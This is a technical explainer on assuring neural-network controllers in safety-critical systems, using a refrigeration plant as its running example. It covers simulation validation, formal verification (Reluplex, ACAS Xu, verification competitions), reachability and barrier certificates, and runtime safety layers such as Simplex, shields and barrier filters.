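All these methods take the disturbance probabilities as given. Corso and colleagues explain that engineers derive them from expert knowledge or data, and both are scarce for rare faults. If engineers know a condenser fan's failure rate only to within a factor of three, an overpressure probability proportional to it is also uncertain by a factor of three, however many simulations they run.

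Correlations between disturbances matter as much as their individual rates. Suppose a fan is out of service 1% of the time and hot afternoons make up 2% of the year. If the two are independent, they coincide 0.02% of the time. But if heat damages fan motors, so that a fan is out 5% of the time on hot afternoons, they coincide 0.1% of the time. A simulator that treats them as independent would then understate how often they coincide by a factor of five, even though both individual rates are correct.

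Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a specification would allow, so they did not have to measure the truck's sensors. The standard deviation of the forward position error was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a real sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well. However, they modelled the errors at successive steps as independent, whereas a real perception system that misplaces a vehicle may well keep misplacing it in the same direction. In the model, 50 successive errors would all fall on the same side less than once in 10¹⁴ sequences, so a small, steady offset is practically impossible.

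### Checking a simulator against a real plant

Engineers can check a simulator by feeding it recorded weather, loads and commands, and comparing the pressures it predicts with the measured ones. They should not test it on records they used to calibrate it. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a similar test for vehicles, in which the same driving software ran in a simulator and on a real road. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two runs for signals such as steering angle and sideways acceleration. Correlation alone is a weak test, because a simulator that always predicts a pressure 1 bar too low still correlates perfectly with the plant.

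For a safety test, the same runs must also fail in the simulator and on the real plant. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. It distinguishes false confidence, when real failures do not appear in the simulator, from false alarms, when the simulator produces failures that do not happen in reality. Of the studies reviewed, 94% reported some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 studies used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Sensor data alone can show that simulated camera images are realistic, for example, but not that a simulated crash would also happen on a road.

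Validation is weakest in rare conditions because they produce so little data. The refrigeration plant might record only 20 decisions a year on hot afternoons with a failed fan. A working shutdown will stop the compressor before the pressure reaches 16 bar, so the records contain almost nothing about pressures close to that limit. The plant may behave differently at those pressures, for instance if liquid refrigerant backs up into the condenser and leaves less surface for cooling. Engineers can switch off a fan on a mild day, but they then have to extrapolate the results to a hot one.

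Rare-failure methods send most of their runs into these poorly tested conditions. A simulator may be accurate to 0.1 bar on average over a year and still be wrong by 1 bar in every run that determines the estimate. Khandait and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect in DIFFTILT, where steering more strongly towards failure can also magnify errors in the learned model.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses data to calculate an upper bound, at a stated confidence level, on the difference between a simulator and the real system. The bound can vary with the system's state and the command. If it were 0.3 bar for the peak pressure, an engineer could count every simulated run that peaks above 15.7 bar as a failure. But extending the bound to unmeasured states requires assuming that the difference changes smoothly between data points, and a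 sudden change in the condenser's behavior would violate that assumption.

When a search finds an individual failure in simulation, engineers can check it by staging the same fault at the real plant, with the shutdown set to act at a lower pressure, and seeing whether the pressure starts to rise as predicted. Checking a probability of 10⁻⁶ at the plant would take the millions of operating hours that the simulation was meant to replace.

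## Mathematical proofs about neural-network controllers

A proof can cover every input in a continuous range, while simulation leaves some inputs untested even after 100 million runs. The proof shows that for every input in a set X, the controller's output is in a set Y. For a refrigeration controller, X might be every combination of pressure, temperature and load in which the pressure is above 15 bar, and Y every command below half load. A program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is outside Y, or it may run out of time without finding either.

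### A network with two neurons

Most of the networks that verifiers handle are built from a simple function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

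The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value of each term. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they allow the first term to be 1 while the second is 0, which would require x to be both 1 and no more than 0.5.

The engineer can do better by splitting the range at 0.5, where the second neuron switches on, and keeping x in the formula:

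- For x from 0 to 0.5, the second term is 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, which proves the claim. Splitting alone would not have proved it, because simple intervals still give an upper bound of 1 for y in the upper half.

### Larger networks

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Practical verifiers save time by not checking the on and off cases separately for most ReLUs.

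Reluplex proves properties of a neural network by constraint solving. It writes the network and the opposite of the desired property as a set of equations and inequalities, then searches for values that satisfy them all. Any such values are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property holds. The search temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input. Reluplex repairs these errors one by one, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

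Newer verifiers mostly use bound propagation, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In the tiny network, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below α(x − 0.5), for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

Setting α = 0 gives only y ≤ 1, but α = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5, which proves the claim without any split. The verifier searches for the values of α that give the tightest bounds.

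The lines rarely fit this well in a large network, so the verifier adds branch-and-bound. It splits the input range, or splits on whether one neuron is on or off, and calculates new bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one. Graphics processors speed this up by working on many parts at once.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard test case for these methods. Once a second it gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its developers first stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried this was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers compressed an early version into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five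 inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. The table gives seven of them.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores well enough | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
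| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: weak left or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

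The 35 counterexamples in the second row resulted from a fault in the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even for a distant intruder, and Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

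The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. Verifiers have since become much faster. In a 2026 competition, three of them settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

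This speed matters for controllers that are retrained often, because every proof must be redone for the new network. If a proof takes two minutes, engineers can redo it after every update.

### From correct advice to safe flight

Each property in the table concerns a single decision. A network could satisfy them all and still let two aircraft collide, because safety depends on how the aircraft respond over many decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole control loop was safe. They made the task easier by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

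Bak and Tran also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run them on every one. Bak and Tran worked backwards from every possible near-collision, defined as aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They calculated which states could have led to each one a second earlier, then a second before that. If such a path reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the aircraft could have started safely and still nearly collided.

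The first attempt divided the near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups and usually found an unsafe path within a minute. The paths also led to near-collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without the rounding. In one case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the protected aircraft was already moving out of its way when the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

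A proof that took 32 minutes showed that the version with rounded inputs never allowed a near-collision when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). But those speeds are faster than an airliner's, and the system was meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. At 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again.

Random simulation revealed much less about these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters for each of two situations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. None of the simulations produced a near-collision when the protected aircraft was flying faster than 452 feet per second.

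Neither these failures nor the proof gives an accident rate. The simulations sampled all speeds and angles evenly, but some are more common than others in real traffic. An earlier evaluation of the networks used realistic encounters and compared the risk of collision with and without the system. That comparison is the right measure of overall benefit, but a system that prevents many collisions can still cause a few new ones, as in the encounter with the intruder behind.

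The same distinction applies to the example refrigeration plant. An engineer might prove that the controller always cuts the compressor load when the pressure exceeds 15 bar, but the pressure could still reach 16 bar if the cut came too late or was too small. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only when it is connected to the requirements of the whole system.

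### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis connects the controller's commands to the safety of the plant. A program starts with a set of possible plant states, calculates every command the controller could give in them, and uses a model of the plant to calculate every state that could follow. It repeats this for each step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period covered. Bak and Tran's method starts from the unsafe states and works backwards to find the states that could lead to them.

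Because exact sets soon become too complicated, most programs enclose them in simpler shapes, and the excess can grow. Suppose the refrigeration controller halves any deviation e from the pressure setpoint at each decision:

e_next = e − 0.5e

If e starts between −1 and 1 bar, it will next be between −0.5 and 0.5 bar. But a program that treats the two terms as unrelated computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 bar. After twelve decisions, or one hour, the computed range would extend about 130 bar either side of the setpoint, although the true deviation would be less than 0.001 bar. Good tools therefore keep track of how the terms are related, as in the two-neuron proof.

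*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes a separate annual competition for verifying closed loops. It is a smaller field, with five tools and 12 problems in 2025. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the plant models in such problems are typically differential equations, sometimes combined with sudden changes of mode.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

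Reachability analysis normally covers a limited period. A certificate can cover all future time with a condition on a single step. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state x. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and at every other state it must satisfy

V(x_next) < V(x)

The function is like height in a valley where the plant can only move downhill. Under suitable technical conditions, the plant must settle at the target. For the controller that halves each deviation e, V = e² works because its next value is 0.25e².

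A barrier certificate proves something weaker but often more useful, namely that the plant never crosses from a safe region into an unsafe one. Suppose the setpoint is 14 bar and outside disturbances w can add or remove up to 0.4 bar between decisions:

e_next = 0.5e + w

If the pressure is within 1 bar of the setpoint now, it will be within 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 bar at the next decision. It will therefore be between 13 and 15 bar at every future decision, and a slightly longer calculation could cover the minutes between decisions. A later section explains how barrier functions can also correct a controller's commands during operation.

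For a complicated plant, V is hard to find by hand, so researchers train a second neural network as the certificate. A verifier checks the condition across the whole region, and researchers can add any counterexamples to the training data. If the check succeeds, the proof holds regardless of how the certificate was trained, because it relies on the verifier.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

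Eight teams entered the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools took part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch-and-bound and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

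The table shows some of the winner's results, using the figures that Ladner and colleagues give.

| Problem | Network parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for common control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera, with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
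| Recognition of traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classification of photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the 18 problems in the last row is to determine whether small changes to one photograph could alter its label, and some allow changes to only a single pixel. A safety certificate for a controller has to hold at every state in the region where the plant operates, which is much harder to prove for a network of the same size. The row therefore doesn't mean that verifiers can prove a controller with 138 million parameters safe.

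The number of inputs is therefore a tighter limit for controllers. If a verifier divides each input range into ten parts, five inputs give 100,000 combinations, but the 50 measurements that Luo's cooling controller used would give 10⁵⁰. Good bounds avoid most of this splitting, but the certificate problems in the competition still had at most six state variables. A closed-loop proof for the refrigeration plant would be easier if the learned controller used only a few measurements.

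### When the plant differs from the model

A closed-loop proof applies to a model of the plant. In the competition's drone problem, that model is itself a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The proof therefore applies to this network, and someone still has to show how far its predictions can differ from a real drone's motion.

Engineers can include an allowance for such differences. In the barrier example, the proof still works if w reaches 0.5 bar, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If a stopped condenser fan added 1.5 bar between decisions, a pressure of 14 bar would rise to 15.5 bar after five minutes and 16.25 bar after the next step. The mathematics would still be correct, but the plant would no longer satisfy the proof's assumptions.

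The frequency of such events limits how much the proof can contribute to meeting a safety target. One relevant fan failure in ten years is a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If even one in a hundred of these failures led to a pressure of 16 bar, the rate of dangerous failure would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds the plant's target. With the proof, the uncertainty is about the fans rather than the network. This is still progress, because engineers have much better data on fan failures than on the mistakes of a neural network.

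### Camera images

A pressure limit is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula that describes every camera image containing a pedestrian. Without one, an engineer cannot define the set X needed to prove that a car always detects pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues note that safety requirements are about objects and their positions in space, while a perception network receives pixels.

Most proofs about images replace the real requirement with one that a verifier can handle. They show that a correctly labelled image keeps its label under any change of up to a fixed amount in each pixel. Even this is difficult to prove. In work by Ladner and colleagues, a network trained to make such proofs easier labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but a verifier could prove the correct label for only 66% under changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Fog, glare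 or unusual clothing can change an image by much more than that.

Other proofs use more realistic changes. In one set of 100 competition problems, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. The winner settled 99 of them, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

To verify a controller that taxis an aircraft using camera images, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined this generator to the controller, so the verifier analyzes a network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, but a runway camera may also record things the generator cannot produce, such as a puddle or a parked vehicle.

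### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore prove a statement that is false for the software in the plant, and changing the processor or a software library can change the software's results again.

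In 2026, the competition's organisers dealt with this by running every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they gave points to the tool that proposed it but did not use it to mark another tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule gives borderline cases an answer that holds on every computer.

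A safety margin is usually enough to account for rounding error in a controller. If the limit is 16 bar and an engineer has shown that rounding error can change the predicted pressure by at most 0.01 bar, it is enough to prove that the predicted pressure stays below 15.9 bar. Rounding the inputs to a grid, as Bak and Tran did, also helps, because the checking program can then run the deployed network on every possible rounded input.

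Verifiers also contain errors. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's fast arithmetic did not guarantee correct answers. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof may go unnoticed. On one set of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. Its proofs may all have been correct, but it had given ten faulty answers on other problems.

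The long-term remedy is for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a much simpler program can check each step. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. Until then, an engineer can at least run two verifiers that share little code.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of reasoning to much more capable AI systems, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

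The argument for this approach is that testing has limits, especially for a highly capable system, which may act in situations its testers never imagined. A proof could cover those situations if the world model includes them. Writing the models and proofs by hand would take far too long, but AI systems could do much of the work. People would not have to trust the AI systems, because a simple program can check a proof however it was found.

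Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such proposals speculative because they consider the necessary understanding of AI components infeasible at present. They prefer to guard these components with simpler systems. Part of the objection has weakened as AI has become better at the mathematical work. Vibecheck, for example, proved 1,947 properties in the competition, only 35 fewer than the winner. But building an adequate world model remains the harder problem. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a world model, but it cannot detect that the model left out a failing fan. A system that acts in an open environment would need a world model that covers far more than any plant model does today.

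Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to try the idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA (2024) divided the programme into three technical areas and opened the first with £3.5 million of funding. That area was to produce the tools for writing models and checking proofs. The plan included AI assistants to help people write and review world models and specifications. The second area covered machine learning.

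ARIA has since moved away from its original plan for the programme's machine-learning area and expanded the work on tools. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, says in *Safeguarded AI* that the first version of the programme's thesis aimed to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. The programme is now shifting towards applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first ones. ARIA also plans to turn the tools into open infrastructure. It accepts funding applications in quarterly batches and expects to support a small number of projects from them.

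The method suits its new applications, software and chips, better than it would suit a power station or a road. Engineers write a program's source code and a chip's logic themselves, so they can give a verifier an almost exact description of either, but they have no such description of how a condenser behaves on a hot afternoon.

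## How deterministic safety layers work

An engineer who cannot prove that a neural network always gives safe commands can instead limit what those commands can do. A deterministic safety layer sits between the network and the plant, and changes or replaces dangerous commands. The engineer has to understand the layer and the plant, but can assume that the network might give any command.

The illustrative refrigeration plant can serve as an example for most of the designs. On a hot afternoon, let its condensing pressure change at a rate of

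0.5u − 0.2 bar per minute

where u is the compressor load, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full load). The pressure then rises by 0.3 bar a minute at full load, stays constant at a load of 0.4, and falls by 0.2 bar a minute when the compressor stops.

### Fixed limits and interlocks

The simplest layer is a fixed limit on each command. If the learned controller outputs a value outside the permitted range, the software substitutes the nearest permitted one. An engineer can check such a limit in minutes, but it has to be set for the worst conditions. The highest fixed load that never lets the pressure rise on this hot afternoon is 0.4, and a plant with that limit would lose 60% of its compressor capacity on cold nights too.

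An interlock can apply the limit only when a stated condition holds, for example by blocking loads above 0.4 when the pressure exceeds 15 bar. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a graded version on a small rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the layer capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it until a person restarted it.

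In normal use the caps made no difference, because the network's speed commands never exceeded 1 metre per second. The team then doubled the network's output to simulate an attack. The rover weaved more, but the layer slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end of the 20-metre course without an emergency stop. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the layer triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

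A system's response can exceed a limit placed on its commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) capped the g-force that a pilot could command in a modified F-16 fighter at 4 g. The measured force still exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than their model of it.

### The Simplex architecture

Some machines need active control to stay safe. A balancing robot, for example, falls over if its motors stop. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, therefore adds a complete second controller. The learned controller normally runs the plant, a monitor checks the plant's state and the proposed commands, and a simple fallback controller takes over when the monitor detects danger. Zheng and colleagues propose the same arrangement for machines that use large pretrained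 models.

The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the fallback controller can return the plant to normal without crossing a safety limit. This region is usually smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment. In the refrigeration plant, let the fallback reduce the load evenly from full to zero over two minutes. After t minutes, the load is 1 − t/2, and the pressure is changing at

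0.5(1 − t/2) − 0.2 = 0.3 − 0.25t bar per minute

The pressure keeps rising for 1.2 minutes and gains 0.18 bar, so at full load the recoverable region ends at 15.82 bar. At 15.9 bar the plant is still below its 16-bar limit, but the fallback can no longer stop the pressure from reaching it.

The monitor has to switch even earlier because the learned controller stays in control until the next check. Full load can add 0.3 bar in a minute, so a monitor that checks once a minute has to switch at 15.52 bar. One that checks every five minutes has to switch at 14.32 bar. A good monitor therefore checks whether the system could still recover from the state that the proposed command would lead to, as well as from its present state.

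Most recoverable regions are too complicated to calculate exactly, so engineers use a smaller region that they can calculate. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds of rotation, and they approximated the region as

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix that they chose to make the region as large as possible. The left side is zero when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. When they pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose control, the value reached 1, and the fallback restored the balance. The monitor also switches if the network's answer arrives late, which is a real risk, since the slowest answer took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

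Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor should check the predicted next state. They omitted this check to save computing time and because the region they used was much smaller than the true one. They demonstrated the mechanism in individual runs but did not measure how often it fails.

### Simplex on a robot and in simulated traffic

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measures how far ahead a monitor has to predict. In the experiment, a delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The injected fault reversed the steering commands, so the robot turned away from the path when it should have turned towards it. Twenty times a second, the monitor predicted the robot's position and checked whether a fallback could recover from there.

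In all 4,000 simulations, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. But these simulations used the same simple equations as the monitor, which left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. The real robot, tested on circular tracks, did much worse. The table combines the results for two fallbacks that the team tested separately and compares them with a layer that could use both.

| Look-ahead | Violations with one fallback | Violations with two fallbacks | Largest deviation |
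|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 19 in 36 interventions | 8 in 12 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 27 in 42 | 9 in 16 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0 in 86 | 3 in 43 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0 in 46 | 0 in 24 | 0.7 m |

The longest look-ahead prevented every violation in 70 interventions, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4% per intervention at 95% confidence.

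The second fallback was meant to give the main controller more freedom. One fallback drives slowly and can recover from more situations, while the other drives faster and gets back to the path sooner. In the idealised simulations, the robot could stray 0.44 metres on average before the layer intervened with both fallbacks, compared with 0.39 or 0.41 metres with only one. This small gain made the layer harder to get right. On the real robot, the combination caused violations that neither fallback had alone, when the layer switched straight to the faster one during a recovery.

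Jäger and colleagues also put the layer around a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a person. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the layer intervened about once per run. They did not run the network without the layer, so it is unclear whether the interventions prevented any violations.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) compared driving with and without a safety layer in a simulator. They made a learned driving model overlook a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. The safety layer used a conventional obstacle detector with a laser scanner and could brake the car. An older version of the layer ignores lanes and may brake hard for an obstacle beside the car's path. The new version takes the lane boundaries from the learned model and releases the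 throttle without braking if the obstacle is in the next lane. Its guarantee therefore assumes that the lane boundaries are correct. A later section covers monitors that depend on perception. Each row of the table covers ten runs per obstacle position.

| Protection | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
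| Older layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New layer | 0 | 0 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, the cars needed no protection, but the older layer still stopped nine of them. The new layer stopped three, and the cars that finished took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, no protected car finished, partly because the team ended each run once the car had braked to a stop.

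In a separate test with different planning software, the layer passed the obstacle's location to the planner before braking. The planner could then choose another path, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

### Shields from logical rules

Some safety requirements concern the order or timing of actions. A shield is a layer that engineers compute from such rules, together with a simplified model of the plant that has a finite number of states. The computation works backwards:

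1. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every state in which all the available commands could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

During operation, the shield blocks any command that could lead to a marked state. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, during and after training.

The backward steps matter because a command that breaks no rule can still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the refrigeration compressor can only be off or at full load, and must run for at least ten minutes after each start to limit wear. Ten minutes at full load add 3 bar. A start at 14 bar breaks no rule at the time, but afterwards either the pressure reaches 16 bar or the compressor stops too soon. The shield therefore blocks every start at 13 bar or above.

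The number of states limits this method. With 100 pressure levels and 11 timer settings, one compressor gives 1,100 states, but ten compressors with separate timers give about 2.6 trillion.

A layer also enforces only the rules it is given. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated highway driving and injected faulty commands that skipped required checkpoints, entered closed areas or used up the fuel allowance. Without protection, the vehicle completed 44% of its missions. The figure was still 44% with a Simplex layer that checked only driving safety, such as collision risk, because most of the faulty commands were safe to drive. A layer that also predicted whether the vehicle could still complete its mission within the rules raised the figure to 73%. Each figure comes from 108 runs.

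### Barrier filters

A Simplex monitor either accepts the learned controller or replaces it. A barrier filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the plant safe. It uses a control barrier function, which measures the remaining margin h and limits how fast the plant may use it up. For the refrigeration plant, h is 16 bar minus the current pressure. Let the filter permit a rise of at most 0.3h per minute:

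0.5u − 0.2 ≤ 0.3h

Solving for the load gives

u ≤ 0.4 + 0.6h

At 15 bar, the margin is 1 bar and the filter allows full load. At 15.8 bar, the margin is 0.2 bar and the highest permitted load is 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52. If the learned controller outputs 0.9, the filter sends 0.52 to the compressor, while an output of 0.3 passes unchanged. At 16 bar, the limit would be 0.4, which holds the pressure constant.

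The pressure approaches the limit but never reaches it. If the learned controller commands full load continuously, starting from 15 bar, the margin after t minutes is e^(−0.3t) bar, which is 0.22 bar after five minutes and 0.05 bar after ten.

This works only if the filter keeps updating its limit. The learned controller makes a decision every five minutes, and if the plant held full load from 15 bar until the next decision, the pressure would reach

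15 + 5 × 0.3 = 16.5 bar

The pressure would cross the limit after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The filter therefore belongs in the PLC, where it can recalculate the limit every second. In one second, the pressure can rise by only 0.005 bar.

The filter also relies on its model of the plant. If a stopped fan halved the cooling term from 0.2 to 0.1 bar per minute, the filter would let the pressure rise towards 16.33 bar. An engineer could design for the stopped fan by using 0.1 in the formula, which gives u ≤ 0.2 + 0.6h. The filter would then allow a load of only 0.8 at 15 bar, even with every fan running.

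With several commands and limits, the filter has to search for the permitted combination of commands closest to the request. Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting limits may leave no permitted combination, and that for some plants the search may not finish in time. Finding a valid barrier function is also hard for a complicated plant with limited actuators. The refrigeration example is easy because a single command directly controls how fast the pressure changes.

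### Checking that a recovery still exists

A predictive filter replaces the hand-designed barrier function with a simulation. At each step, it simulates the fallback from the plant's current or predicted state and checks that the recovery stays within the limits. In the refrigeration plant, it would simulate the two-minute reduction in load and find the peak pressure. More elaborate versions search for a recovery plan instead of testing a fixed one.

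Singletary and colleagues flew such a filter on the X-62A, the modified F-16. Its fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. The software repeatedly simulated that turn from the aircraft's current state and recorded the smallest margin h to any boundary along the way. It then mixed the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β sets how late the fallback begins to take effect. Far from a boundary, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. If the simulated turn would only just stay inside the boundary, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

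In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept partial control. Other tests added a vertical boundary that the aircraft could not cross. The filter turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary even while the pilot was trying to roll towards it.

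The only violations were small overshoots in g-force. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 20% per test, and Singletary heads a company that develops this kind of safety software. But the flights show that the method can work on a fast aircraft with a very simplified model, which treated the F-16 as a single point and ignored the wind.

### Ground-collision avoidance and learned pilots

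The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety layer that has been in operational use on fighter aircraft for years. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the totals as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Edwards Air Force Base describes one case in which a trainee pilot had lost consciousness under high g-forces.

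These were real failures of the main controller, in this case the pilot, rather than faults that researchers had injected. The saves are strong evidence that such a layer can prevent accidents, but they do not show how often it acts too late or unnecessarily. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies an intact aircraft into the ground, a type of crash that causes three quarters of F-16 deaths.

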